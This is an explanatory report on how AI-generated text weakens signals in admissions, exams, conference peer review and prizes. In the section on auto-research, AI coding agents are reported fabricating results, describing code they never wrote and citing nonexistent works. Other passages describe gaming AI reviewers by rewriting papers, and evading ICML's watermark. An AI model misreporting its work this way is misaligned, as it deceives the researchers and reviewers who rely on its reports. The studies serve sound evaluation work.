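Admissions readers also have difficulty telling AI work from human work. The medical-school readers gave higher average scores to AI statements, which they could barely recognise as AI. In a similar spine surgery study that Ramos reviews, eight faculty members and fellows could not distinguish AI from human fellowship statements. Ramos lists it among the studies whose readers tended to think the AI documents were better. Some readers can tell the difference, as the two physical therapy raters showed.

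The harm this does depends on how heavily programmes rely on the personal statement. Menon and colleagues report that 74% to 78% of residency programmes use it when deciding whom to interview, and about half use it in the final ranking. But Steele, Steratore and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Artificial Intelligence-Generated and Human-Written Personal Statements*, note that programme directors rank it among the least important factors. Both can be true if most programmes read the statement but few give it much weight.

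Letters of recommendation show the loss of information more clearly. In *Implementation of Artificial Intelligence in Writing Letters of Recommendation*, experienced faculty scored letters for residency applicants on a five-point scale. Letters written by people averaged 3.63 for stronger applicants and 2.85 for weaker ones, while AI letters averaged 4.13 and 4.17 respectively. The AI letters scored higher, but a programme trying to find the stronger applicants would have learned more from the human letters.

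Real admissions decisions may be less affected. In *Estimating the Prevalence of Generative AI Use in Medical School Application Essays*, Spies, Ratts and Hagemann (2026) ran an AI detector on 6,000 essays submitted to one American medical school. The detector rated 12.3% of the main personal essays from the 2023–2024 cycle as more likely than not to involve AI, compared with 2.7% two years earlier, before ChatGPT. Applicants in the later cycle had to certify that their essays were not the product of AI.

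The detector's score did not predict who got an interview or a place. Readers may have given little weight to polish, grades and test results may have mattered more, or the detector may have been too imprecise to reveal a modest effect. The title of *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* suggests instead that such essays put applicants at a disadvantage.

Good prose can count against an applicant. *Detecting Artificial Intelligence–Generated Versus Human-Written Medical Student Essays* describes how the Technical University of Munich rejected an application for a master's course because the essay was "too well written", which suggested that AI had written it. A court upheld the decision. If other universities reason the same way, people who write unusually well will have to prove that they wrote their own essays.

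### Was polish ever fair?

Some people think admissions lost little when personal statements stopped being informative, because readers had always partly rewarded applicants for having access to editing help. Ramos argues that a statement should count only for verifiable information about what the applicant has done, and that AI may reduce the disadvantage of having less money or less fluent English. Spies and colleagues also see that possibility, but point out that an AI-written essay gives the school less insight into the applicant.

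The argument is strong on fairness. An applicant whose parents paid for an editor did not deserve the extra marks, and a free chatbot reduces that advantage. But the old statements could still have contained useful information. Tailored proposals on Freelancer.com took only a minute or two, and anyone could have paid for help with them, yet they predicted who would finish the job well. Galdin and Silbert also cite a 2022 study by Gandil and Leuven, which found that written essays were an important signal of student quality in college admissions.

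A medical school could check whether the scores it gave personal statements before ChatGPT predicted how its students later performed. If they didn't, the school can drop the statement without loss. If they did, it needs another way to get the same information.

### Supervised exams

The most direct response is to watch students while they work. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (Topaz and Bahl, 2026) reports that Princeton University held 168 scheduled take-home final exams in spring 2025 and 49 a year later. The paper mainly examines an economics course at Brown University that used both take-home and supervised exams.

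In spring 2026 the professor, Roberto Serrano, let students take the midterm at home, without books and on their honour. Enrolment rose from the usual 30 or so to 86, and the class averaged 96 out of 100. Serrano then announced a supervised final, after which 27 students dropped the course or skipped the exam. The other 59 averaged 95.7 on the midterm and 48.8 on the final. Serrano concluded that at least 50 students had used AI on the midterm.

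The correlation between midterm and final marks is stronger evidence than the fall in the average. A harder exam, less time or more anxiety could also lower everyone's marks, but the students who did best on the midterm should still have tended to do best on the final. Topaz and Bahl simulated classes affected in these ways and found that the correlation should have been roughly 0.4 to 0.7, but the actual correlation was 0.06. With 59 students, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.3, so a weak link is possible, but the midterm marks barely predicted who would do well under supervision.

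Take-home marks used to be more informative. Topaz and Bahl cite a study of about 2,000 students during the pandemic, before modern AI assistants, in which marks from unsupervised online exams correlated at 0.59 with the same students' supervised marks.

The Brown scores can't show why the link broke. Either AI answers or a final that tested quite different knowledge would have broken it. The scores also can't show that any particular student cheated, and Topaz and Bahl say that the scores alone cannot justify punishing anyone.

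A supervised exam measures what a student can do alone, quickly and without the usual tools. It ensures that the student did the work, but it can't assess a research project or an argument that takes weeks to develop. Scarfe and colleagues note that in-person exams partly measure rote memorisation, and that take-home exams are easier for students with some mental health conditions or with responsibilities outside university. In-person exams also require rooms and invigilators. Webcam supervision doesn't require rooms, but it may put students under stress. In two online courses, average marks were 13.5 and 18.6 percentage points lower with a webcam than in earlier unsupervised classes. The researchers attributed the drop mainly to the webcam deterring cheating, but acknowledged that being recorded may have made some students perform worse.

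### Oral exams and staged drafts

Teachers could also let students write at home and then question them about what they submitted. An oral exam tests whether students can explain their choices and respond to an objection they haven't prepared for. A student might still pass with an essay that AI wrote, but would at least have shown some understanding of it.

The main drawback of oral exams is the time they take. Examining each of the 86 students at Brown for twenty minutes would have taken one examiner almost 29 hours, and adding a second examiner to make the marks more reliable would have doubled that. Oral exams also end anonymity. The examiner can see and hear the candidate, so accent, confidence and appearance may affect the mark, and people who are anxious or working in a second language may do worse than their knowledge deserves.

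Neither Reading nor Brown compared its written marks with an oral exam, so the case for oral exams has to rely on reasoning about how they work. A university could test that reasoning by orally examining just a random sample of students and checking whether their oral marks predict supervised exam results better than their essay marks do.

Teachers can also ask for evidence of how the work developed, such as an outline, a draft and a revision, or the document's editing history. The Freelancer.com data offer some indirect support for this. After ChatGPT's release, the time workers spent on a proposal still predicted a five-star job almost as strongly as before, even though the text no longer did. But employers couldn't see how long workers had spent, so they had no reason to fake it. If students earn marks for time and drafts, they can leave a document open or ask AI for a rough version followed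 by a better one.

Feedback on an early draft can be worth the extra marking time even if it catches nobody using AI. The students most at risk of being wrongly suspected are those who plan in their heads, write on paper or finish in one sitting, because they may have done all the work themselves but have little evidence of it.

### Letting students use AI

Teachers can also permit AI and assess what students do with it. The mark then measures what the student and the AI can do together, which is reasonable if the course prepares people for jobs in which they will have AI. It is weaker evidence of what the student could do without AI.

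Skill with AI seems to vary. On Freelancer.com, most workers submitted the AI tool's letters with few or no changes, but those who had previously written better letters tended to spend longer editing. When the same worker spent one standard deviation longer on editing, the chance of a job offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, an increase equal to about two-thirds of the average rate for AI-assisted letters. The editing may not have caused the offers, since workers may take more care over jobs that suit them. The tool also narrowed the differences between workers' letters, and assessments that allow AI may separate strong from weak students less well for the same reason.

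*Participatory Co-Design and Evaluation of a Novel Approach* reports on university coursework designed around AI, with evidence from focus groups and interviews. Staff found marking slow at first because they had to evaluate both the AI's contribution and the student's, and they had trouble telling the two apart. They got faster with practice. Students said improving the AI's output took so much effort that their workload did not fall.

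The students also worried about fairness and unequal access to AI. In the study by Wani and colleagues, giving ChatGPT the marking criteria and more structured instructions raised some of its marks to 80%, so students who know how to prompt a model, or who can pay for a better one, may have an advantage. A university can reduce that advantage by giving everyone the same model and teaching them to use it. Otherwise, students who can afford a better subscription may gain the kind of advantage that students who could afford an editor used to have.

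## What does acceptance by peer reviewers now show?

When peer reviewers accept a paper, other scientists treat it as worth building on, and employers count it in its authors' favour. Both conclusions were less reliable than they seemed even before AI could write a paper.

### Two committees, the same papers

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has tested its own reviewers twice. In 2014 it sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees, and the two people in charge later analysed the results, as Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*. The 2021 organisers repeated the experiment on a larger scale, which Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) describe in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*

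| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Share of papers with conflicting verdicts | 26% | 23% |
| Share of accepted papers that the other committee did not accept | 49% | 51% |

(The 580 papers include 118 that their authors withdrew after seeing the reviews.)

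If the 2021 committees had accepted the same share of papers at random, they would have disagreed on about 35% of them. Cohen's kappa for their actual verdicts is about 0.35.

Each committee accepted about 23% of the papers, including 49% of those the other committee accepted and 15% of those it rejected. If all we know about a paper is that it got into NeurIPS, we should raise our estimate of its chances with a second committee from 23% to about 49%, which is useful information but still leaves the odds about even.

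Some of the conflicts were over papers that a committee had marked as borderline. When Beygelzimer and colleagues counted these as agreements, the disagreement fell to 16%. But on 24 papers, each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite verdicts. The committees would have disagreed more if the conference had been more selective. If it had accepted only the papers they picked for talks and special mention, one committee would have left out 89% of the other's choices.

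Discussion among reviewers may not make peer review more reliable. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) describes an experiment on grant applications in which reviewers on the same panel agreed more after discussion, but separate panels agreed less with each other. In another experiment, with 65 medical proposals, the kappa between two panels was 0.23 whether they discussed the proposals or averaged their reviewers' scores.

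Cortes and Lawrence estimate that, after allowing for harsh and lenient markers, about half the variation in NeurIPS scores was opinion that a paper's other reviewers did not share. Reviewers can also agree and be wrong, so Cortes and Lawrence checked how often the 2014 papers had been cited seven years later. Among 414 accepted papers, the correlation between review scores and citations was only 0.05, which is not statistically significant. Among rejected papers, higher scores went with more citations. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying weak papers and poor at identifying strong ones. Citations are a rough measure of quality, and accepted papers have fairly similar scores, which weakens any correlation, but it should still have been higher than 0.05 if reviewers could recognise the best papers.

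More papers have since fallen near the borderline at ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* reports that high ratings have become rarer there, and cites an earlier observation that submissions grew most among papers rated between 5.6 and 6.6, where a 6 is a weak recommendation to accept. The ratings can't show whether AI is the cause, but with more papers near the borderline, more decisions depend on who happens to review the paper.

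### Three papers by The AI Scientist

The best-known attempt to get AI papers past human reviewers took place at an ICLR workshop in 2025. It used a later version of The AI Scientist, the system whose papers Gupta and Pruthi had checked for copying. The system proposed ideas, wrote and ran the experiment code, analysed the results and wrote complete manuscripts. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe the attempt in full in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, published in *Nature* in March.

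With the organisers' consent, researchers submitted three papers by an AI system to a workshop on the limitations of deep learning, which welcomed negative results. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers under review came from AI, but not which ones. One AI paper, which reported that a method had not worked as hoped, received scores of 6, 7 and 6. Its average of 6.33 was above the workshop's usual threshold for acceptance and, according to Sakana AI (2026), the company behind the system, higher than 55% of the human papers. The other two AI papers did not meet the threshold.

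The workshop never published the successful paper, because the researchers had decided beforehand to withdraw all three after review. They did not want to set a precedent before the field had agreed on rules for AI-written research. The organisers said they would very likely have accepted it, but they skipped the meta-review, in which they weigh the reviews and make the final decision. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) acknowledges that they could still have rejected the paper at that stage.

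AI wrote every word of the three papers, but the researchers filtered the system's output by hand at each stage and submitted what they considered the best three. Lu and colleagues reply that without this filtering the system would still have produced the same papers, among others, at a higher total cost. That is a good defence of the claim that AI can write a paper of this standard, but it doesn't show how good the system's papers usually are.

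The workshop was also fairly easy to get into, accepting 70% of submissions compared with 32% at the main ICLR conference. Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn't ready* quotes Jodi Schneider, an information scientist who was not involved, as saying that a mediocre graduate student could surely get one paper in three into such a venue.

The researchers also reviewed the three papers and were harsher than the workshop's reviewers. They judged one good enough for the workshop and none good enough for the main conference. *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) includes a review in which the team gave one paper 3 out of 10 by workshop standards and 2 by conference standards. The team found a wrongly described figure, duplicated figures, a missing citation and results too thin to support the conclusions. Elsewhere the system credited the LSTM,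 a well-known type of neural network, to a 2016 work, although Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced it in 1997.

### What one acceptance out of three can support

One acceptance in three submissions gives a 95% confidence interval for the true acceptance rate of about 1% to 91%. If each AI paper had the same 70% chance of acceptance as an ordinary submission, the workshop would accept at most one of the three about 22% of the time. If each had only a 10% chance, it would accept at least one about 27% of the time. The result is therefore consistent with a system as good as the workshop's typical entrant, and also with a much worse one.

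Acceptance shows that a paper written entirely by AI can get good scores from human reviewers who don't know its origin. That was new, but it is easier than it sounds because peer review is noisy. Even papers that one NeurIPS committee rejected had a 15% chance of acceptance by the other, so someone who submitted 20 different papers of that standard could expect about three acceptances. Jeff Clune, one of the researchers behind The AI Scientist, told Scientific American that the system produced a paper within 15 hours for roughly $140. At that price, 20 papers would cost about $2,800.

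When reviewers cannot tell AI work from human work, acceptance is weakened more as evidence about the maker than as evidence about the work. A long list of accepted papers used to show, at a minimum, that somebody had put in the months of effort needed to write them.

### Stronger cases

Another system, Zochi, had a paper accepted at a more selective venue in 2025. *zochi publishes a paper* reproduces the announcement by Intology, Zochi's developer, that the Association for Computational Linguistics had accepted the paper for the main proceedings of its annual conference. The conference received more than 8,300 submissions that year and accepted 1,700 for the main conference, or about 20% (ACL, 2025). However, people checked Zochi's results before submission and corresponded with the reviewers. The acceptance is therefore evidence of what Zochi and its developers could do together, and the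 developers may have removed the kind of mistake that reviewers would have had most trouble finding.

The strongest recent case doesn't depend on human reviewers. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tested an autonomous system built at Google on 107 research problems from recent papers at leading AI conferences. The system's solution beat the best human result on 86 of them, and the average improvement was about 25%. The paper's project page also describes an audit that re-ran the code to confirm every reported number, compared each method with its implementation, and found that all 1,814 references existed.

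Re-running the code checks the outcome, so it is better evidence that the results are real than conference acceptance would be. It can't show that a result is interesting or that the paper explains it correctly, because those judgments need a reader. Nam and colleagues used two AI reviewers for this, which gave the system's papers higher average ratings than accepted human papers.

### Complex writing changed its meaning

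Reviewers have little time, and good writing used to be one sign of competent authors. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (*Science*, 2025), Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues examined how AI has changed what good writing indicates. They collected 2.1 million preprints, papers posted online before or without formal publication, from January 2018 to June 2024.

To measure how complex the writing was, they reversed the sign of the Flesch reading ease score, a standard formula:

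reading ease = 206.8 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

Text that averages 20 words per sentence and 1.7 syllables per word scores about 43. Text that averages 28 words and 2 syllables scores about 9, which means it is much harder to read.

Among papers from 2023 onwards with no sign of AI help, those with more complex writing were more likely to be published in a peer-reviewed journal or conference, while among AI-assisted papers they were less likely to be. Kusumegi and colleagues found this pattern in all three preprint collections, and again when they used reviewers' scores instead of publication, with 28,000 reviews of the 7,243 papers submitted to ICLR 2024. They found the same reversal for promotional language.

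Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex AI prose often disguises weak science, but they measure the quality of the science by the reviewers' verdicts. The complex AI-assisted papers did not do well, which they would have done if the prose had fooled the reviewers. The reviewers may have noticed that the science was weak, or they may have recognised the style and marked the papers down for it, in which case some of the papers may have deserved higher scores.

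Detection of AI use is also imperfect. Kusumegi and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023, compared its word choices with the originals, and looked for the same differences in later abstracts. This method covers only the abstract, can't show which co-author used AI, and almost certainly misses people who edit AI text heavily, who would then count as unassisted. If careful editors also tend to be careful researchers, this would make the contrast between the two groups look larger than it is.

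The study also does not show that AI made any paper worse, and Kusumegi and colleagues say they cannot identify causes. Authors choose whether to use AI, and those with thin results or a close deadline may be more likely to use it. The data end before today's much stronger models were released.

### What the files revealed

Even a reviewer who looks past the prose can judge only what the paper reports. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared papers with the code and records behind them. Three AI agents each wrote 39 papers on computer science topics, with only brief guidance. An automated reviewer from Stanford scored each manuscript from the text alone. Three AI reviewers then scored it again with access to the agent's files, and the researchers also inspected the papers and files.

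| Agent | Score from the manuscript | Score with the files | Papers that contradicted their files | Papers with false references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% | 36% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% | 8% |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% | 72% |

Some papers gave numbers that did not match the logged results, and some described components that the code did not contain. Kimi Code invented results or reported comparisons it had never run. Claude Code occasionally made up results when an experiment failed. The false references include works that don't exist and real works cited with the wrong authors or details.

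Reviewers who saw only the manuscripts scored Claude Code's papers half a point higher than Codex's and about the same as the average human submission to ICLR 2025. When reviewers could also open the files, Claude Code's lead almost disappeared. Codex had written more honest but less impressive papers, often presenting them as small pilot studies. Different reviewers gave the two sets of scores, so scores may have fallen overall partly because the second group was stricter. That can't explain the contradictions, which the researchers confirmed by hand.

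Zhang and colleagues judged that none of the 117 papers would meet the standard of a leading conference. They did not inspect the files behind any human papers, so we can't say how much more often AI papers contradict their own records than human papers do. The manuscript-only reviewer was also an AI. Human readers might have been more suspicious, but they could not have checked reported numbers against logs they had not seen.

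The Stanford tool was a weak judge even of human papers. It gave accepted ICLR papers an average score of 5.59 and rejected ones 5.34, while human reviewers had given the same papers 6.54 and 5.02. It gave ScientistTwo's papers 5.7, but this adds little to what re-running the code had already established, because the tool's scores barely separate accepted papers from rejected ones.

Human reviewers miss fabrications too, including references they could have looked up. ACL (2026) says its reviewers spotted many nonexistent references, which led to rejections, but its final checks found others in more than 100 papers it had already accepted. The statement does not establish whether people or AI made them up.

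### AI on the other side of the desk

AI now writes many of the reviews as well. The detection company Pangram classified 15,899 of the 75,800 reviews at ICLR 2026, or 21%, as entirely AI-generated, according to *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026). Pangram found signs of some AI use in more than half of the reviews, Naddaf reported in *Nature*. In independent tests, Pangram very rarely flagged human texts as AI-generated, so false alarms are unlikely to account for much of the 21%.

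Two years earlier, AI had assisted with at least 15.8% of ICLR reviews, according to an estimate cited in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because someone who asks AI to polish a review has still formed a view of the paper. Even so, where an AI-assisted review could be paired with a human one, the assisted review gave the higher score 53.4% of the time. In *The AI Review Lottery*, Russo, Horta Ribeiro and Davidson (2025) conclude that such reviews raised both scores and acceptance rates.

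Baumann and colleagues also compared how well the two kinds of review predicted the conference's decisions. They used 8,015 papers that had at least one review of each kind and averaged the human and AI scores separately. They then calculated the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one. The AUC was 0.82 for human scores and 0.71 for AI scores; guessing would give 0.5.

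This comparison is partly circular, so it doesn't by itself show that people are better judges of papers. The people who decide read the reviews first. If they trust human reviewers more, or discount a review that looks machine-made, human scores will predict their decisions better even if AI scores are just as accurate. The human average probably also covers more reviews per paper, which makes it more reliable. Many of the "human" reviews had some help from AI. A fairer test would use both kinds of score to predict the verdict of a second committee that had seen neither.

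Other results give better reasons to be wary of AI verdicts. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, a 2026 study of six AI reviewers, one reviewer rated 7% of 150 papers a weak accept or better, while another rated 99% of the same papers that highly. For comparison, ICLR 2026 accepted 27.4% of its valid submissions. An author's chances would depend heavily on which model reviewed the paper.

An automated reviewer can also match people's overall accuracy while making different mistakes. Lu and colleagues built one and tested it on ICLR 2025 decisions. Its balanced accuracy was 66%, the same as when one NeurIPS committee's decisions were used to predict another's. But by their calculation, the human committees accepted 17% of the papers that the other committee rejected, while the automated reviewer accepted 52% of the papers that ICLR had rejected. If many weak papers were submitted, such a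 reviewer would accept far more of them than a human committee would.

Adding more AI reviewers helps less than adding more people, because AI reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) reports on a study in which Yuxiang Wei and colleagues tested eight models from different developers on 1,404 conference submissions. Together, the eight models agreed with independent human ratings about as well as 2.4 to 3 human reviewers would. Their combined reviews still left out 33% to 47% of the weaknesses human reviewers named. Both results measure agreement with people, who may have been wrong or listed trivial faults.

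AI reviewers are also easy to manipulate. Baumann and colleagues gave a language model a paper and its AI review, and asked it to rewrite the paper. The rewritten papers scored 0.45 points higher with AI reviewers, even though the research hadn't changed. Most venues let authors use AI to improve their writing, so doing this usually breaks no rules.

### Better criticism than verdicts

AI looks much more useful when reviews are judged by whether they help the author. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and from three AI models that could read the manuscript, supplementary files and code. The scientists decided whether each criticism was correct and important, and whether the reviewer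 had given enough evidence for it.

| Reviewer | Correct | Passed all three tests |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92% | 48% |
| Worst human reviewer of each paper | 79% | 36% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82% | 50% |

GPT-5.2 was wrong more often than the best human reviewer, but its correct criticisms were more likely to be important. Its lead over that reviewer on the combined measure was statistically significant, while the other two models scored about the same as the best human. About a quarter of the AI criticisms raised something no human reviewer had mentioned. But two AI reviewers made the same criticism about 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two humans, so three AI reviewers would give an author less varied criticism than three people.

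The comparison may somewhat favor the AI reviewers. They could make at most five criticisms per paper, while human reviewers made about nine on average. A reviewer limited to five can leave out the weak ones, which raises the percentage that pass, though Kim and colleagues regard the cap as a handicap. The scientists also had to say which AI reviewers matched the human ones, so they must have known which reviews came from AI. This study also uses expert judgment as its ground truth, and when two scientists rated the same criticism, they agreed on its importance only 60% of the time, choosing from three options.

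In a larger trial, the AI conference AAAI-26 gave each of 22,977 papers one clearly labelled AI review alongside the human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI reviews took less than a day to produce and cost under a dollar per paper. In 5,834 survey responses, authors and committee members rated the AI reviews higher than the human ones on six of nine criteria, with the biggest advantages in finding technical errors and raising points that people had not considered. They rated the AI reviews worse for dwelling on minor issues, making technical errors and giving unhelpful suggestions.

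The survey was voluntary, so people with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer. The preference for AI was stronger among authors than among committee members, and authors had a reason to prefer it, because the human reviews came with scores that could get their papers rejected, while the AI reviews contained no score or recommendation. About 49% of the committee members who responded said the AI review had overlooked something a human would probably have caught, and only 14% said it had changed their view of the paper.

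Neither study shows that a conference could let AI decide which papers to accept. No AI replaced a human reviewer at AAAI-26, and the 45 scientists judged individual criticisms. A reviewer can find genuine problems in a paper without knowing whether they justify rejecting it.

### The rules in 2026

Conferences differ in how much they let reviewers use AI. Baumann and colleagues report that ICLR 2026 allowed reviewers to use language models when writing reviews, and that AAAI supplied AI reviews itself. NeurIPS prohibited AI for the main reviewing tasks in 2025. In 2026, ICML, another large machine-learning conference, let authors choose whether their reviewers could use language models to understand the paper and polish the review, or not use them at all.

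ICML tried to enforce the stricter option by watermarking the papers it sent to reviewers, which would reveal when a reviewer had given a paper to a language model. It flagged about 1% of reviews as breaking a rule the reviewers had explicitly accepted, and rejected 497 papers, around 2% of submissions, as a penalty. A watermark can only catch people who don't think to remove it, and Baumann and colleagues still consider such a rule impossible to enforce.

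The rules for authors are just as hard to enforce. Yanan Sui, who chaired the workshops at ICLR 2026, told Scientific American that the main conference did not allow papers written purely by AI and that authors had to declare how they had used it. Sui also admitted that conferences and journals usually lack reliable tools for detecting AI contributions. An author who doesn't disclose using AI will therefore often get credit for writing the paper, while disclosing it may lead reviewers to think less of the work.

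## What happens when juries award prizes to work of uncertain origin?

Organisers who award a literary prize usually mean both that the winning story was the best one entered and that its author achieved something by writing it. A jury that reads without seeing names can settle only which story it prefers. Hiding the names stops judges from favouring friends and famous writers, but it also removes most of the information that might help them work out who wrote each story.

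Not every prize honours a person's writing. Yu's *Award-Winning AI Literature* lists a 2025 Lumen Prize award to a program by the poet Sasha Stiles, which composes a new poem whenever someone refreshes the work. By contrast, Ellah Wakatama, chair of the Caine Prize for African Writing, describes the prize as having "people at the centre". Photography contests usually involve a further claim, that a camera recorded what the picture shows. Judges who see only the finished picture may be unable to check that either.

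### Drafts and notes at the Commonwealth prize

In May 2026, readers alleged that several regional winners of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize had used AI. The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, investigated and concluded that none of the winners had used it to write their stories.

The allegations centred on "The Serpent in the Grove" by Jamir Nazir, the Caribbean winner. *Write Me a Commonwealth Story* (Kejera, 2026) recounts that the detector Pangram was run on every winning story since 2012 and labelled Nazir's, along with stories by two other writers, as at least partly AI-made. The literary magazine Granta, which had published the winners for more than ten years without helping to choose them, asked the chatbot Claude about Nazir's story. *Rausing Statement* (Rausing, 2026) reports that Claude's long answer leaned towards AI involvement but ended by pointing to passages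 that didn't fit that conclusion. Both tools based their assessments on the finished text.

The Foundation looked at how the writers had worked. Its director-general, Farook (2026), says in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* that it held detailed discussions with all the regional winners and examined their working drafts, time-stamped documents and notes. Aruparayil, one of the winners, told The Independent (*AI scandal engulfs prestigious short story prize*) that her story had "had only human hands and eyes on it", and gave the Foundation material showing how it had developed. The Foundation also consulted the judges. It did not use detectors because it was concerned about artistic ownership and about consent to upload unpublished work.

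Drafts and other records of how a story was written, called process evidence, can settle questions that the finished story can't. A reader with only the finished story can only guess why a strange sentence is there. A draft may show an earlier version of the sentence, and the author can explain the change.

More than 7,800 writers had entered, and at least seven people had read each winning story. These readers admired the stories, but the Foundation needed a month of different work to establish who had written them. Scroll.in's *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* (2026) reports that the Foundation named Nazir the overall winner on 30 June. Granta has since stopped entering publishing partnerships in which it has no editorial control.

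### Forensic analysis at the Caine Prize

In November, the Caine Prize cleared its 2026 winner, Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza, of a similar allegation. His story "The Blue Fighter" had won the $10,000 award in October. An article in The Atlantic then reported that Pangram had labelled the whole story as AI-generated, except for an excerpt from another author's poem.

The Caine Prize opened a review on 11 October and announced the result a month later. Its *Press* page reports that the review found no evidence that Kundizeza had used generative AI, and that the award stands. Reviewers interviewed him, the judges and The Shallow Tales Review, the magazine that first published the story. An independent digital forensics investigator analysed the metadata of his drafts, such as when each file was created and edited. There were four Word documents, representing up to 27 hours of writing and editing.

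The author and the magazine also supplied documents showing how the story developed between April and June 2025, when Kundizeza corresponded at length with the poet whose work had inspired it. This strengthens the evidence, because a publisher and a poet can confirm dates and conversations without relying on anything on the author's computer.

Pangram did very well in the independent tests described earlier, but a good average over thousands of texts cannot settle a dispute about one story. The review had direct evidence of how this story was written.

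Some critics also pointed to differences between "The Blue Fighter" and Kundizeza's earlier work. He replied, in ABC News' *Zimbabwe’s Caine Prize winner rejects claim he used AI* (2026), that writers don't work from "a single fixed template" and can improve a great deal in five years. Comparing a story with the writer's older ones may help when little time has passed, but otherwise it penalises writers for improving.

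### Who gets accused

NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026) describes all the authors accused in this year's prize disputes as nonwhite. Kundizeza said that AI is biased against African writers and that they should challenge such accusations. Others on social media asked whether critics were unfairly targeting Black authors.

The pattern alone can't show why these writers were accused. The Caine Prize is for African writing, and the Commonwealth prize draws heavily on Africa, Asia and the Caribbean, so most of the winners anyone examines will be writers of colour. Somebody would have to check other prizes just as closely to tell whether the pattern comes from bias in the accusations or from the choice of prizes. But scrutinising only certain prizes would itself be unfair to their winners.

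Kejera, whose own story made the Commonwealth shortlist in 2020, also objects to some of the supporting evidence. In the Caine case, critics had cited stereotypes about African life as a further sign of AI, and others had said that Nazir won because prizes reward a postcolonial formula. Kejera reread the winning stories since 2012 and found shared features, such as reflective characters and experimental structure, but no formula. Many of the stories also make their subject clear within two paragraphs, which Kejera suggests is because first readers, often volunteers, have hundreds of stories to read and favour ones they can grasp quickly.

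People were writing stereotypes and crowd-pleasing openings long before ChatGPT, so neither is good evidence of AI. A false accusation can also harm a writer. Dancey-Downs, in *Literary prizes are for writers, not machines*, expects accused authors to have trouble shedding the stigma, whether or not they used AI. Kundizeza told Mutsaka (2026), in *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations*, that he was "relieved" but that the episode had been unnecessary.

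### Three judges who were certain

Expert readers can be as confident and as wrong as a detector. In 2024, the University of California, Santa Barbara held a student story contest that accepted human, AI and mixed work. Park (2026), the head judge, describes it in *Creative Writing and AI*. Three literature scholars read 41 stories without knowing how the entrants had made them, then opened the entrants' files documenting their process. People had written 16 alone, AI had written four, and 21 were collaborations.

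Before opening the files, all three judges felt certain that the story "Being Ashore Is a Trap" involved a lot of AI. MingXin Du had written it without AI, in 15 to 30 hours. The judges took its slightly odd prose as a sign of a machine. "Echoes of Steel and Flesh", which sounded more natural, was entirely AI-generated and had taken less than an hour. The judges' agreement did not guard against error, because they shared the same wrong idea of what AI writing sounds like. In a contest that banned AI, three experts might have backed an accusation against Du.

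The four AI stories finished in the middle of the ranking. The winner, "Stargazers", was a human-AI collaboration, but that means little because 21 of the 41 entries were collaborations. Its author, Rachel Chang, asked AI what a robot would find interesting about stargazing and built a plot from the answers. She drafted the story in a mixture of Chinese and English, had Claude 3 Sonnet translate it and expand some descriptions, and revised the result. It would be misleading to call the story either human or AI work.

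Park concludes that telling human from machine work is "virtually impossible". The contest doesn't support a claim that strong, because Park doesn't report how often the judges were right across all 41 stories. Also, most entrants were novices, and professional writers' work might have been easier to tell from a 2024 model's.

Entirely AI-written work has won prizes too. Yu describes a 2023 science fiction competition in China in which the organiser invited Shen Yang to enter a story produced over 66 rounds of prompting, and did not tell the judges that AI had written it. The story won a second prize, but so did 17 others, and about 90 of roughly 200 entries won something, so the award was less exclusive than it sounds.

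### Pictures that gave themselves away

In two picture contests in 2026, the organisers did establish that winners had used AI in ways the rules didn't allow.

The first case came in July, when a public photography contest in the Chinese city of Hohhot gave first prize to a picture of three sanitation workers laughing on a bench while one poured water from a kettle. Global Times' *First-prize winner in city photography contest disqualified* (2026) reports that a viewer noticed garbled characters on two of the vests. The organiser, a city arts federation, confirmed that AI had generated the picture, revoked the award and suspended the contest. It also admitted shortcomings in its judging standards.

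Two months earlier, commenters had noticed similarly suspicious lettering on a Coca-Cola bottle in a finalist's picture in the Hasselblad Masters photography competition, according to DIYPhotography's *Hasselblad Disqualifies AI image from Masters 2026 Competition, Replaces Finalist*. Hasselblad removed the picture after a review.

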